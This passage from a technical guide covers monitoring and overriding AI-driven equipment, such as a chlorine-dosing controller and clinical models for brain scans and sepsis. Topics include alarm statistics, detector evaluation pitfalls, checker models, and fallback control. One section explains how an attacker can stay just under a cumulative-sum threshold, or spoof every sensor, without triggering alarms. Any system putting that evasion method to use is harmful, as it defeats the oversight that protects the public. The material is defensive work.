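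A declared baseline can include the same limit if the plant writes it in, but a fixed maximum pump rate is a crude substitute for the physical calculation, which accounts for the flow. A pump rate of 1,500 grams an hour gives a dose of 3 milligrams per litre when the flow is 500 cubic metres an hour, and 6 milligrams per litre when the flow is 250.

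## Turning deviations into alarms

The dosing controller's behavior constantly differs in small ways from the water plant's baseline. Most of these differences are noise, so the plant needs a rule for deciding which ones should alert a person. A more sensitive rule shortens the *detection delay*, the time from the start of a fault to the alarm, but produces more false alarms.

### The cumulative-sum rule

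The simplest rule raises an alarm when a single difference exceeds a limit. That works for a doubled dose, but a small, lasting rise can stay under the limit for months. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, adds the differences together. At each step it calculates:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

The rule raises an alarm when S(t) exceeds h. x(t) is the latest difference, and k is an allowance subtracted each time so that ordinary noise does not build up. The sum cannot fall below zero, so a long run of low doses cannot cancel out a later overdose.

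Suppose the baseline predicts a dose of 2 milligrams per litre, and normal doses vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.1. The plant measures x in standard deviations, and sets k to 0.5 and h to 4. From the third minute the controller starts to dose slightly too much:

| Minute | Dose (mg/L) | x | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.96 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.13 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
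| 4 | 2.09 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.16 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 2.07 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.18 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 2.14 | 1.4 | 4.7 |

The alarm comes in minute 8, five minutes after the first high dose. No single dose is even two standard deviations from the prediction, so a limit of three standard deviations on individual doses would have missed the change. To catch doses that are too low, the plant would run a second sum with the signs reversed.

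The manual for SAS, a statistics package, explains how to choose h and k from the *average run length*, the average number of readings before an alarm. This should be long when nothing has changed and short after a shift. Standard statistical tables give these values for one sum with k at 0.5:

| Change in the average | Readings until an alarm, h = 4 | Readings until an alarm, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
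| None (a false alarm) | 335 | 931 |
| Rise of 0.5 standard deviations | 27 | 38 |
| Rise of 1 standard deviation | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| Rise of 2 standard deviations | 3.3 | 4.0 |

At one reading a minute, raising h from 4 to 5 increases the average time between false alarms from 5.6 hours to 15.5, but the plant takes two minutes longer to detect a rise of one standard deviation. Each further unit of h adds about two minutes to that delay and nearly triples the time between false alarms. With h just under 9, the plant could expect about one false alarm a month and a delay of 18 minutes.

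A limit on single readings catches small shifts much more slowly than a pair of cumulative sums. According to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a limit of three standard deviations in either direction gives a false alarm every 370 readings on average. The same limit takes about 44 readings to catch a rise of one standard deviation. A pair of sums with h at 5 catches that rise in about 10 readings and gives a false alarm only every 465.

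These figures assume independent readings with normally distributed noise. Doses a minute apart are not independent, so false alarms would probably be more frequent than the tables predict. The plant can check this by running the rule on several months of its own recordings and counting the alarms.

### Why most alarms are false

A monitor that is almost always right can still produce mostly false alarms if the events it looks for are rare. Axelsson illustrates this in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) with a medical test that is 99% accurate and a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. Overlooking the disease's rarity is known as the *base-rate fallacy*.

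Faults in a working controller are rare too. Suppose the controller is faulty for one second a month, and the plant's monitor makes one decision a second, wrongly flags 0.1% of normal seconds and catches 95% of faulty ones.

- A day has 86,400 seconds, so the monitor produces about 86 false alarms a day, or 2,592 in a 30-day month.
- It produces an average of 0.95 real alarms a month.
- Roughly one alarm in 2,700 is therefore real.

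Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change this ratio. Axelsson reaches the same conclusion for a small computer network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even with perfect detection, a third of the alarms would be false at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and about 98% would be false at 1 in 1,000.

Axelsson had no experimental data on how many false alarms security staff tolerate. Studies of power stations, paper mills and similar workplaces suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false.

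### Fewer false alarms from the same monitor

The plant could group each alarm with the previous one if they came within ten minutes of each other, which would turn 86 scattered false alarms a day into about 47 groups. Grouping reduces the count much more when false alarms come in bursts, as they might after a sensor is knocked. If the 86 alarms came in bursts of ten, the plant would have fewer than nine groups a day. But a real alarm in the middle of a false burst would be easy to overlook.

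Averaging the readings over a longer window also reduces false alarms. If the monitor made one decision a minute at the same error rates, it would produce 1.4 false alarms a day. This suits faults that last at least a minute. The monitor would probably miss a one-second fault, because averaging would divide the fault's size by 60 but the noise by less than eight.

The largest improvement comes from requiring a second signal, such as a separate chlorine sensor, to agree. If the two signals have independent errors and each wrongly flags 0.1% of normal seconds, both will wrongly flag the same second only once in a million normal seconds. However, requiring agreement also lowers the chance of catching a faulty second from 95% to 90%.

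| Arrangement | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| One decision a second | 86 | 1 in 2,700 |
| Grouped, scattered false alarms | 47 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Grouped, bursts of ten | 8.6 | 1 in 270 |
| One decision a minute, for a fault lasting a minute | 1.4 | 1 in 46 |
| Two independent signals | 0.09 | 1 in 4 |
| Two signals, with 5% of the first one's false alarms shared | 4.3 | 1 in 145 |

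The last row shows how much independence matters. Two chlorine sensors may share a power supply, a calibration fluid or a patch of dirty water, and two programs that read the same sensor are both exposed to all its faults.

Different algorithms can also fail together when the process changes. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) examined five detectors on recordings from SWaT, a small water-treatment plant that researchers use for security experiments. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of moments in the normal training data. On later normal data, four of the five flagged between 78% and 80% of moments. Even if the plant had raised an alarm only when two of those four agreed, it would have had alarms in at least 56% of these later moments.

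### How many alarms staff can handle

ISA-18.2, the main American standard on alarm management, suggests that an average of about 150 alarms a day (roughly one every ten minutes) is very likely to be acceptable for one operator, and that about 300 (roughly one every five minutes) is the most an operator can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as a flood. EEMUA 191, a British industry guide, also treats one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable.

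The limits cover every alarm that reaches the operator, including those from tanks, valves and power supplies. At 86 false alarms a day, the dosing monitor alone would use more than half of the acceptable number. ISA-18.2 also reserves the word "alarm" for events that need a timely response, and a signal that is wrong 2,700 times out of 2,701 hardly justifies such a response.

The plant could therefore use two thresholds. Crossing a low value of h would add an entry to a list that an engineer reads each morning, and crossing a high value would alert the operator on duty. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* takes a related approach to computer security, proposing waiting-time policies instead of acting on every signal, which is costly, or ignoring them all.

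### From research to operation

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why anomaly detection was so popular in research on network attacks and so rare in practice. They gave five main reasons:

- Machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its examples than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, while an anomaly detector usually has only normal examples and has to assume that they cover everything normal.
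- Mistakes cost more than in other uses of machine learning. A poor book recommendation does little harm, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can be disastrous.
- An alarm that means "this is unusual" does not explain what happened or what to do about it.
- Ordinary network traffic varies so much that a stable idea of "normal" is hard to find.
- Researchers lack realistic public data for testing, and attackers adapt to whatever detector they face.

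Sommer and Paxson advised anomaly detection researchers to pick a narrow task and to understand what a detector's results mean.

Industrial equipment should be an easier case because it is repetitive. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), recorded the traffic of a large American water facility and found that 91.5% of its signals never changed. But the results from SWaT show that repetitive processes also drift. One of the four failing detectors scored attacks above normal moments 84% of the time, but its fixed threshold made it useless. When Shi and colleagues kept recalculating the threshold from recent data, false alarms fell to 3.3% of normal moments and the detector caught 71% of attack moments. At one decision a second, that rate would still produce about 2,850 false alarms a day.

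*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) most directly tests the gap between research and operation. Blakely compared 11 detectors on a widely used simulation of a chemical process and on recordings from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. The same software added artificial disturbances to both, scaled to each sensor's normal range. Blakely capped every detector's false-alarm rate at 0.1%, which is about three false alarms a day for a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds. Some detectors decided less often and would raise fewer.

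The table gives the share of disturbed readings that the best detector of each type flagged. "Classical" detectors use older statistical methods, and "neural" ones use neural networks.

| Disturbance | Classical, simulation | Classical, real facility | Neural, simulation | Neural, real facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Unstable control loop | 100% | 100% | 90% | 1% |
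| Artificial oscillation in flow | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |
| Old readings replayed as live ones | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The neural detectors' good results mostly disappeared on the real facility. The classical detectors still did well, scoring 100% on seven of the nine disturbances. But each score comes from the classical detector that did best on that disturbance, so an operator would need to run several. Blakely also tested the detectors on the same period they were trained on, which may have inflated the results. The comparison cannot show whether simulation itself caused the gap, because the two processes also differ.

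None of the detectors flagged the replayed readings, because these were genuine readings from normal operation. The plant's manual water samples would be a better defence against replay.

Some failures followed directly from what a detector measured. One classical method looked only at how quickly readings changed, so it did no better than chance when a disturbance shifted a sensor by a constant amount. When a sensor froze, the same method rated it less suspicious than a healthy one, because a healthy sensor always has some noise. CUSUM would eventually catch a constant shift larger than k, so each kind of rule could catch some faults that the other misses.

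These studies support Sommer and Paxson's view that evaluation is difficult and that "normal" is unstable, even for machinery that mostly repeats itself. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026) also objects that simulations lack the noise and irregular faults of real plants. Wolsing (2026) adds that two industrial systems are rarely identical, and that research on detectors is still split between particular protocols and processes.

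Research has made more progress on alarms that people can understand. *GeCos Replacing Experts* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presents GeCo, which automatically builds readable models of the process from recordings of normal operation. GeCo was the fifth detector in the SWaT comparison and the only one to keep its false-alarm rate near the intended level, at 1.3%. On a different water system, though, it was much worse at separating attacks from normal operation.

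### How point adjustment inflates scores

Some detectors get impressive scores in the research literature because of how they are scored. Under *point adjustment*, a detector that flags any moment of a fault gets credit for flagging every moment of it.

Suppose a recording lasts 10,000 minutes and contains one 500-minute fault. A detector that flags 1% of minutes at random would flag about five minutes inside the fault and 95 outside it.

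| | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty minutes credited as caught | 5 | 500 |
| Faulty minutes missed | 495 | 0 |
| False alarms | 95 | 95 |
| F1 score | 0.02 | 0.91 |

The detector has learned nothing about the process, yet it scores 0.91 out of 1. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) reports a similar score of 0.89 for random scores.

Point adjustment treats one alarm as enough to detect a fault, which is reasonable because an operator needs only one to start investigating. But it gives a single lucky hit credit for the full length of the fault, while counting false alarms one at a time. It also ignores delay, so a detector that flagged only the last minute of a 500-minute overdose would get the same credit as one that flagged the first. According to *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025), most other metrics also handle delay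 poorly.

Researchers still use the method, though some now also report the unadjusted score. *SRLR* (2025), a paper on attacks against industrial controllers, reports both scores. The adjustment makes little difference in its tests on a power-grid control system, where one detector's F1 score rises only from 0.336 to 0.354.

Lyu also tested the metrics that have replaced point adjustment. With a single attempt, a random detector rarely came close to a real one on any of them. But researchers sometimes run a detector many times and report only the best result. When Lyu allowed 41 random attempts on a collection of 250 recordings, the best attempt scored within 10% of the best real detector on 98% of the recordings under affiliation-F1, a popular metric, and on 8% under VUS-PR, a metric based on precision and recall.

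A water company comparing products should therefore ask how many separate faults each product caught, how long it took to catch them, and how many false alarms it produced per day on a real plant.

### Measuring the harm that can go undetected

Even a properly measured detection rate applies only to the faults included in the test. Urbina and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who knows the detector's model and threshold and always stays just below that threshold. The detection rate is then zero by definition, so they measure how much harm the attacker can do without triggering an alarm.

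They plot the damage an undetected attacker can do against the average time between false alarms. Both axes use practical units, such as metres of water and minutes. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is harder to interpret, because the number of alarms it produces depends on how often the detector makes a decision. If one detector's curve lies below another's, an attacker who evades the first detector can do less damage for the same average time between false alarms.

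The dosing controller shows why CUSUM does well on this measure. With a single-reading limit of three standard deviations, an attacker could add 0.3 milligrams per litre to every dose, or 150 grams of chlorine an hour at the usual flow. With CUSUM at k = 0.5 and h = 5, the attacker could raise the running total to just below the threshold once, then add only 0.05 milligrams per litre to each dose. That comes to about 29 grams in the first hour and 25 grams in each later hour. An ordinary fault would not keep the total just below the threshold, and its noise would eventually set off the alarm.

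Urbina and colleagues tested single-reading limits and the cumulative rule on a room-sized water-treatment plant. In one experiment, they made an acid-dosing pump ignore commands to switch off while reporting that it had obeyed. Only the cumulative rule detected this. In another, they falsified the level sensor of a water tank to make it overflow. With single-reading limits, undetected attacks could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became very frequent. The cumulative rule prevented a spill while raising a false alarm about every 170 minutes.

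That is still more than eight false alarms a day from one tank. The estimate is also rough, because it comes from an eight-hour run without attacks, which would contain only about three false alarms at that rate.

The acid-dosing results were less reassuring. A pH below 5 would damage the plant's membranes and pipes. An attacker could reach that level in just over five minutes without being detected by the best model, and in less than three minutes with the weaker models. Better detection therefore slowed the attacker but could not prevent the damage, and five minutes gives staff little time to intervene.

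The measure can also miss an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator. Such an attacker can supply exactly the readings the detector predicts while driving the process into an unsafe state. The difference between prediction and reading then stays at zero, and no choice of k or h will produce an alarm.

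## Telling a wrong output from an unusual one

The dosing controller's doses can be usual or unusual, and either kind can be right or wrong for the water:

| | Right for the water | Wrong for the water |
|---|---|---|
| Usual dose | 2 milligrams per litre on a mild day at normal flow | 2.5 milligrams per litre every day since installation, because the chlorine sensor has always read 20% low |
| Unusual dose | 3 milligrams per litre after a storm washes mud into the reservoir | 4 milligrams per litre with no change in the water |

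A learned baseline raises alarms only for the unusual doses, so nobody has a reason to look into the constant 2.5.

Suppose the controller aims for a reading of 1.8 milligrams per litre downstream, but the sensor reads 20% low. The controller raises the dose to 2.5, which brings the reading to 1.8 while the water actually contains 2.25. The plant's physical prediction may not reveal the error if engineers estimated the loss from the same sensor. They would have got 28% instead of the true 10%, so their prediction would match the false reading exactly. With the true loss, the prediction would be 2.25, and the low reading should stand out.

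The plant therefore needs evidence that does not depend on the controller or its sensor, such as a water sample tested with a separate kit. It should take some samples at random times, because if it sampled only after alarms, it would never check a usual dose.

Most AI products have outputs that are harder to check. A hospital cannot take a sample to find out whether an AI read a brain scan correctly, but it can compare the reading with another model's or wait to see what happens to the patient.

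### Five models check a sealed product

In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested the first approach on a commercial product that checks CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. The product returns a yes or no and marks the suspicious images, but the vendor does not disclose its design or training data.

The researchers' Ensembled Monitoring Model consists of five neural networks with different designs, each trained separately to do the same job as the product. All five examine every scan, and the monitor counts how many agree with the product's answer. If the product reports bleeding and two or fewer agree, the radiologist should disregard the product and read the scan in the usual way. If the product reports no bleeding, the radiologist should disregard it only when all five disagree. When all five agree with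 the product, the radiologist can be more confident in either answer.

The results for 2,919 scans were:

| | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 34.9% |
| All scans | 2,327 | 592 | 20.3% |

Disagreement was a useful warning, since the product was wrong four times as often when at least one model disagreed with it. But all five models agreed with 138 of its 592 wrong answers (about 23%). Most of these scans showed either very faint bleeding or something that closely resembled blood.

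Fang and colleagues divide the 138 into 21 "positive" and 117 "negative" cases. Their counts match the dataset's totals only if these labels describe the product's answers, in which case 117 of the 138 would be missed haemorrhages. The monitor would have made a radiologist more confident that those patients had no bleeding.

Bleeding was present in 45% of the test scans, far more than in ordinary practice. The ratio of useful alarms to false ones (unnecessary reviews of correct answers) changes when bleeding is rarer, so the researchers also calculated results for three lower rates of bleeding.

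| Scans with bleeding | False alarms per 1,000 scans, product said yes | Errors corrected, product said yes | False alarms per 1,000 scans, product said no | Errors corrected, product said no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.9 | about 8 | 11 | about 23 |
| 15% | 4.5 | about 10 | 13 | about 11 |
| 5% | 1.4 | about 11 | 14 | about 4 |

The false-alarm figures come directly from the paper. The corrected errors, also per 1,000 scans, follow from the accuracy gains it reports, which assume that a radiologist who takes a second look is always right. Fang and colleagues conclude that checking the product's "yes" answers is worthwhile at all three rates, but checking its "no" answers only at 30%. The second conclusion seems too strict. At 5%, radiologists would review about 18 scans to find four missed haemorrhages, and many hospitals might accept that, because a missed haemorrhage can be fatal.

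The main drawback is the amount of training data needed. The researchers used 18,370 labelled scans from a public competition, and the benefit of more data began to level off at about 10,000. Using four or five models generally worked better than using fewer. The competition's licence allows only academic and non-commercial use, so a hospital might have to assemble its own collection. Fang and colleagues suggest that language models could extract the labels from existing radiology reports.

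### When the checker makes the same mistake

If five models each independently repeated half of the product's 592 errors, all five would repeat only about 3% of them, or fewer than 20. In fact, all five repeated 138. The models had the same training data, and a faint haemorrhage is hard for any of them to detect. The product may also have been trained on the same public scans, though only its vendor knows whether it was.

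A hospital could buy a second product instead of training its own models. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) compared three sealed products on 3,902 head scans from a Swedish hospital. Aidoc's product found 90.3% of the known haemorrhages. The other two, whose vendors asked to remain anonymous, found 61.4% and 63.6%.

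The products did worse on the cases where a second opinion would have helped most. Of the 24 haemorrhages that the first radiologist missed, Aidoc's product found 17 (71%), while the anonymous product with the 63.6% overall score found only three.

Even these figures may be too high. Both radiologists read 3,517 scans as clear, and none of the three products flagged them. Nobody examined those scans again, so the study counts any haemorrhage that both the radiologists and the products missed as a correct negative.

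Language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A model that grades a less accurate model therefore tends to overrate its accuracy, because it marks their shared mistakes as correct.

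Adding more models may not solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of the questions at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar problem in forecasting, where the errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

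The tasks of embedded devices differ from exam questions and forecasts, but for these devices too, a checker that uses different evidence is probably worth more than several that use the same evidence.

### The Epic sepsis model

An operator can also compare an AI's outputs with what happens later. Hospitals have done this with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a large American vendor of patient-record software, supplies and controls the model, and the hospital sees a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. The model is not a physical device, but the hospital is in a similar position to the operator of one. The hospital can check the scores against its medical records, which show which patients developed sepsis.

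*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, compared with 50% for guessing.

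Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the difference came mainly from how each side defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Its model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised for themselves. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and excluded scores from after the clinician had acted. They found that, of all the patients with sepsis, the model had flagged only 183 (7%) who had not received antibiotics in time.

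Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Version 2 did better in all four, but its performance varied considerably. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was a score of 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a threshold that works in one hospital could fail in another. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still had version 1.

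In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) show that the result also depends on what counts as one prediction. They studied version 2 at three hospitals near Boston without adjusting it to local data. The AUC was 0.86 when they used only each patient's highest relevant score, but 0.62 when they assessed predictions hour by hour, as a clinician would encounter them.

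| Test | Version | AUC | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | 1 | 0.63 | 12% |
| Four health systems | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Four health systems | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Boston area, one score per patient | 2 | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Boston area, hour by hour | 2 | 0.62 | 4% |

If 4% of alerts are true, there are 24 false alerts for every true one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours made the AUC even worse, at 0.53, probably because early false alerts suppressed later alerts closer to the onset of sepsis.

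### Outcomes that arrive late

The dosing controller's effect reaches the downstream sensor in 20 minutes, and a laboratory culture for bacteria takes about a day. A model that predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days cannot be fully scored for at least a month. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking such a model against an earlier outcome, such as survival after five days. This gives a faster warning but could miss a fault that affects only predictions of later deaths.

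True outcomes are often unavailable while a system is running. Operators then monitor changes in its inputs or predictions instead, as Naveed, Barnett and colleagues explain in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025). But this method detects unusual data, so, like a baseline, it can miss wrong outputs that look normal.

When outcomes arrive, the operator should check more than the AUC, which measures only whether a model ranks patients in the right order. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes kidney-injury models that ranked patients equally well for nine years while their predicted risks became less accurate. If a model gives every patient half the true risk, its AUC can be perfect, but too few patients will reach the risk threshold for treatment.

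### Outcomes that the AI has changed

A correct warning can look false when clinicians act on it and prevent the predicted complication. Suppose a model flags 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients, and 40 of those 100 would develop a complication without treatment. Another ten cases will occur among unflagged patients. Clinicians treat everyone flagged and prevent 30 of the 40 complications, so those 30 correct warnings look like false alarms.

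| | Without treatment | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients with the complication | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 40% | 10% |
| Share of cases the model caught | 40 of 50, or 80% | 10 of 20, or 50% |

The model appears to perform worse as the treatment becomes more effective. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) warn in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that hospitals could abandon an effective model for this reason.

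The simplest remedy is to hide the model's output for some randomly chosen patients and see what happens to them. But this may be unethical once clinicians rely on the model. The alternative that Ansari and colleagues propose is to estimate how many complications the model prevented and correct the record:

true share of correct alerts = recorded share + (complications prevented per patient ÷ share of patients flagged)

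In the example, the model flagged a tenth of the 1,000 patients and prevented 30 complications, or 0.03 per patient. The corrected share is 0.10 + 0.03/0.10, or 40%, which is correct.

The 0.03 is hard to estimate, since a hospital has to know both how well the treatment works and how much more of it clinicians gave because of the model. If sicker patients were more likely to get the treatment, for example, a simple comparison would underestimate its benefit. Ansari and colleagues have tested the correction only in simulations. It applies to models that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient, so it would not work directly on Epic's model, which produces a new score every 15 minutes.

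A model can also influence which of its outputs are counted as correct. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. An alert could prompt those orders and so make its own prediction more likely to be counted as correct. The proportion of patients with sepsis did not change after version 2 arrived, which suggests that the effect was small. Tuttle and colleagues avoided the problem because their hospitals were running the model without yet showing its scores to clinicians.

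If an engineer at the water plant spots an excessive dose and overrides it, the water sample will be normal and the AI will look better than it is. The plant therefore needs to record both the dose the controller requested and the dose the pump delivered.

### Similar inputs, different decisions

Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, present a method that requires neither outcomes nor a second model. Their tool, Clemont, stores every input that an AI receives and the decision it makes. For each new decision, the tool searches for earlier cases that meet two conditions:

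- distance between the inputs ≤ ε
- distance between the outputs > δ

The operator chooses both limits. If the search finds a match, the tool raises an alarm and lists the conflicting cases for a person to examine.

The plant might treat two moments as similar if the flows differ by at most 5 cubic metres an hour and the chlorine readings by at most 0.02 milligrams per litre. It could then allow the doses to differ by at most 0.2. Suppose the flow on Monday is 500, the reading is 1.80 and the dose is 2.0, while on Thursday the figures are 502, 1.81 and 2.6. The tool would raise an alarm on Thursday, but it could not tell which dose was wrong, if either. Both might be right if Thursday's water was dirtier, so the plant should record every condition that could justify a different dose.

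Comparing each new case with every old one becomes slow as the record grows. Clemont can instead index the older cases so that it can skip most of them, search a short list of the newest cases in full, and rebuild the index periodically. Gupta and colleagues tested it on a sequence of 10.5 million decisions, which the plant would take 20 years to produce at one a minute.

Comparing images takes more memory. For images of about 150,000 numbers each, two versions of the search needed 65 and 75 gigabytes. The researchers also used another neural network to reduce each image to 384 numbers that describe its content, which brought the memory needed below 600 megabytes. Two images then count as similar if they show similar things, but the check depends on how well the second network's numbers reflect that similarity.

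In tests on standard datasets about people, the share of decisions that conflicted with an earlier one ranged from zero to 55.4% for ordinary models. Models trained specifically for robustness or fairness generally produced fewer conflicts. A conflict proves that the AI does not always treat similar inputs alike, but an AI with no conflicts so far may still produce one when later inputs arrive.

The main weakness of checking an AI's decisions for conflicts is that the AI can be consistently wrong. A controller that mistakenly raises the dose whenever the flow rises would do so every time, so its decisions would never conflict.

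Consistency checks can also reveal that a vendor has changed its model. Guan and colleagues report that GPT-4 chose a different answer 25.5% of the time when researchers gave it the same radiology exam questions several months apart. But a different answer after an update might mean that the new model has corrected an old mistake.

### Choosing a check

| Method | What the operator must capture | Main cost | Delay | Errors it can miss |
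|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent measurement | The physical result | Instruments and staff time | Minutes to a day | Faults between samples |
| Second model | Inputs and outputs | Thousands of labelled examples, or another product | Usually seconds | Mistakes that both models make |
| Later outcomes | Outputs and outcomes | Good records and expert review | Minutes to years | Faults hidden by treatment, overrides or poor labels |
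| Consistency monitor | Inputs and outputs | Storing and searching past decisions | Until a similar input arrives | Mistakes that the AI repeats every time |

The water plant can use all four if it splits the sensor signals. It should probably start with independent measurements, which are cheap and can expose a dose that has been wrong since installation.

The hospital with the AI-equipped MRI scanner has fewer options because the raw data stays inside the machine, so staff cannot give it to a second model or look for similar inputs. They can still compare finished images with later evidence, such as a biopsy or an operation that reveals a lesion missing from the scan. But doctors are less likely to perform either on a patient whose scan looks clear, so the hospital may never learn about some of the lesions that the software removed.

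## Intervening from outside the device

A passive monitor can detect an overdose but cannot stop one. If the dosing controller doubles the dose at the usual flow, the pump adds an extra 1,000 grams of chlorine an hour until a person or another machine intervenes. The water plant has five ways to stop an overdose.

| Action | What it needs | How fast it works | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
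| Call a person | Staff with the authority to act | Minutes, or longer at night | Little, but people can be late or mistaken |
| Block a network connection | A firewall or switch that the plant controls | Seconds | Any function that uses the connection |
| Limit or replace a command | A gateway between the controller and the pump | Milliseconds | Correct responses to rare events, or all control if the gateway fails |
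| Hand over to a fallback controller | A second controller, its own sensor signals and a switch | Seconds | Performance, because the fallback is simpler |
| Cut power | A relay, or a person at the breaker | Seconds, but restarting takes much longer | The whole process, including disinfection |

The most drastic action is not always the safest. Some pumps keep their last setting when commands stop arriving, so cutting the controller's power after a bad command could let the overdose continue. Cutting the pump's power stops the chlorine, but the plant then sends out more than eight cubic metres of undisinfected water a minute unless it also closes the outlet.

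Staff also need to know who may intervene. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), CISA's guide to security that assumes an intruder is already inside the network, advises operators to define in advance when and where to disconnect systems, and to authorise particular people to do it. An operator might shut down at once if an intruder reaches the safety network, but keep running if the intruder has reached only a disconnected engineering workstation. The guide is about attacks, but a plant with a faulty AI has to make the same decisions.

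### Blocking a connection

Blocking the vendor link stops remote commands and updates, but a model that runs on the device will keep setting doses. The link is encrypted, so a firewall can block an unwanted update while letting a diagnostic message through only if the two use different addresses.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), in guidance it published with CISA and other agencies, recommends disconnecting in stages, with a trigger set in advance for each. The water plant's plan could have four stages:

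1. Allow vendor access only during agreed maintenance periods.
2. Block the vendor link if the controller contacts an unknown address or its behaviour changes without explanation.
3. Block every connection except the one to the pump if the doses also become suspect.
4. Disconnect the controller from the pump and use the fallback controller if a dose breaks the safety limit.

A firewall can also protect the controller from the rest of the plant. Lee (2026), in *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, recommends letting only authorised devices connect to equipment that nobody can patch. Lee warns that when equipment is completely disconnected, staff and contractors often reconnect it through temporary links that become semi-permanent.

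### Limiting a command

The plant could put an *inline gateway* between the controller and the pump. This is a small computer that every command must pass through. Because the plant's Modbus commands are unprotected, the gateway can read a pump rate and change it. If the maximum dose is 3 milligrams per litre and the flow is 500 cubic metres an hour, it would reduce a command for 2,000 grams an hour to 1,500. The gateway also needs a minimum dose.

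Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, review similar safeguards for AI that runs telecommunications networks. They propose a layer between the AI controllers and the network that can accept, modify, delay or reject an action, or reverse one that has already taken effect. The layer can use limits set by the operator, the conditions at the time of each decision and a record of how earlier decisions turned out, and it does not need to see inside the AI. The design is still a proposal, and they leave measuring its speed to future experiments.

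They also point out that a decision can become invalid after the layer has accepted it. If the flow falls by half, for example, a pump rate that the gateway already approved gives twice the dose. Checking only new commands would miss this overdose, so the gateway has to repeat the check whenever the flow changes.

Changing a command can disrupt the controller. The pump's confirmation would show 1,500 when the controller had sent 2,000, so the controller might report an error or send the command again. It might also respond to the lower chlorine reading by requesting more chlorine, causing a sudden jump in the dose when the gateway lifts the limit. Engineers should test for both problems before relying on the gateway.

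### How a fallback controller takes over

*Run-time assurance* designs use a trusted mechanism to monitor an untrusted controller and intervene when necessary. One such design, the *Simplex architecture*, adds a simpler controller that can take over. Crenshaw (2008) traces the idea to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. Sha illustrates it with a sorting program that can use any new component, however unreliable, because it can fall back on BubbleSort, a slow but simple method.

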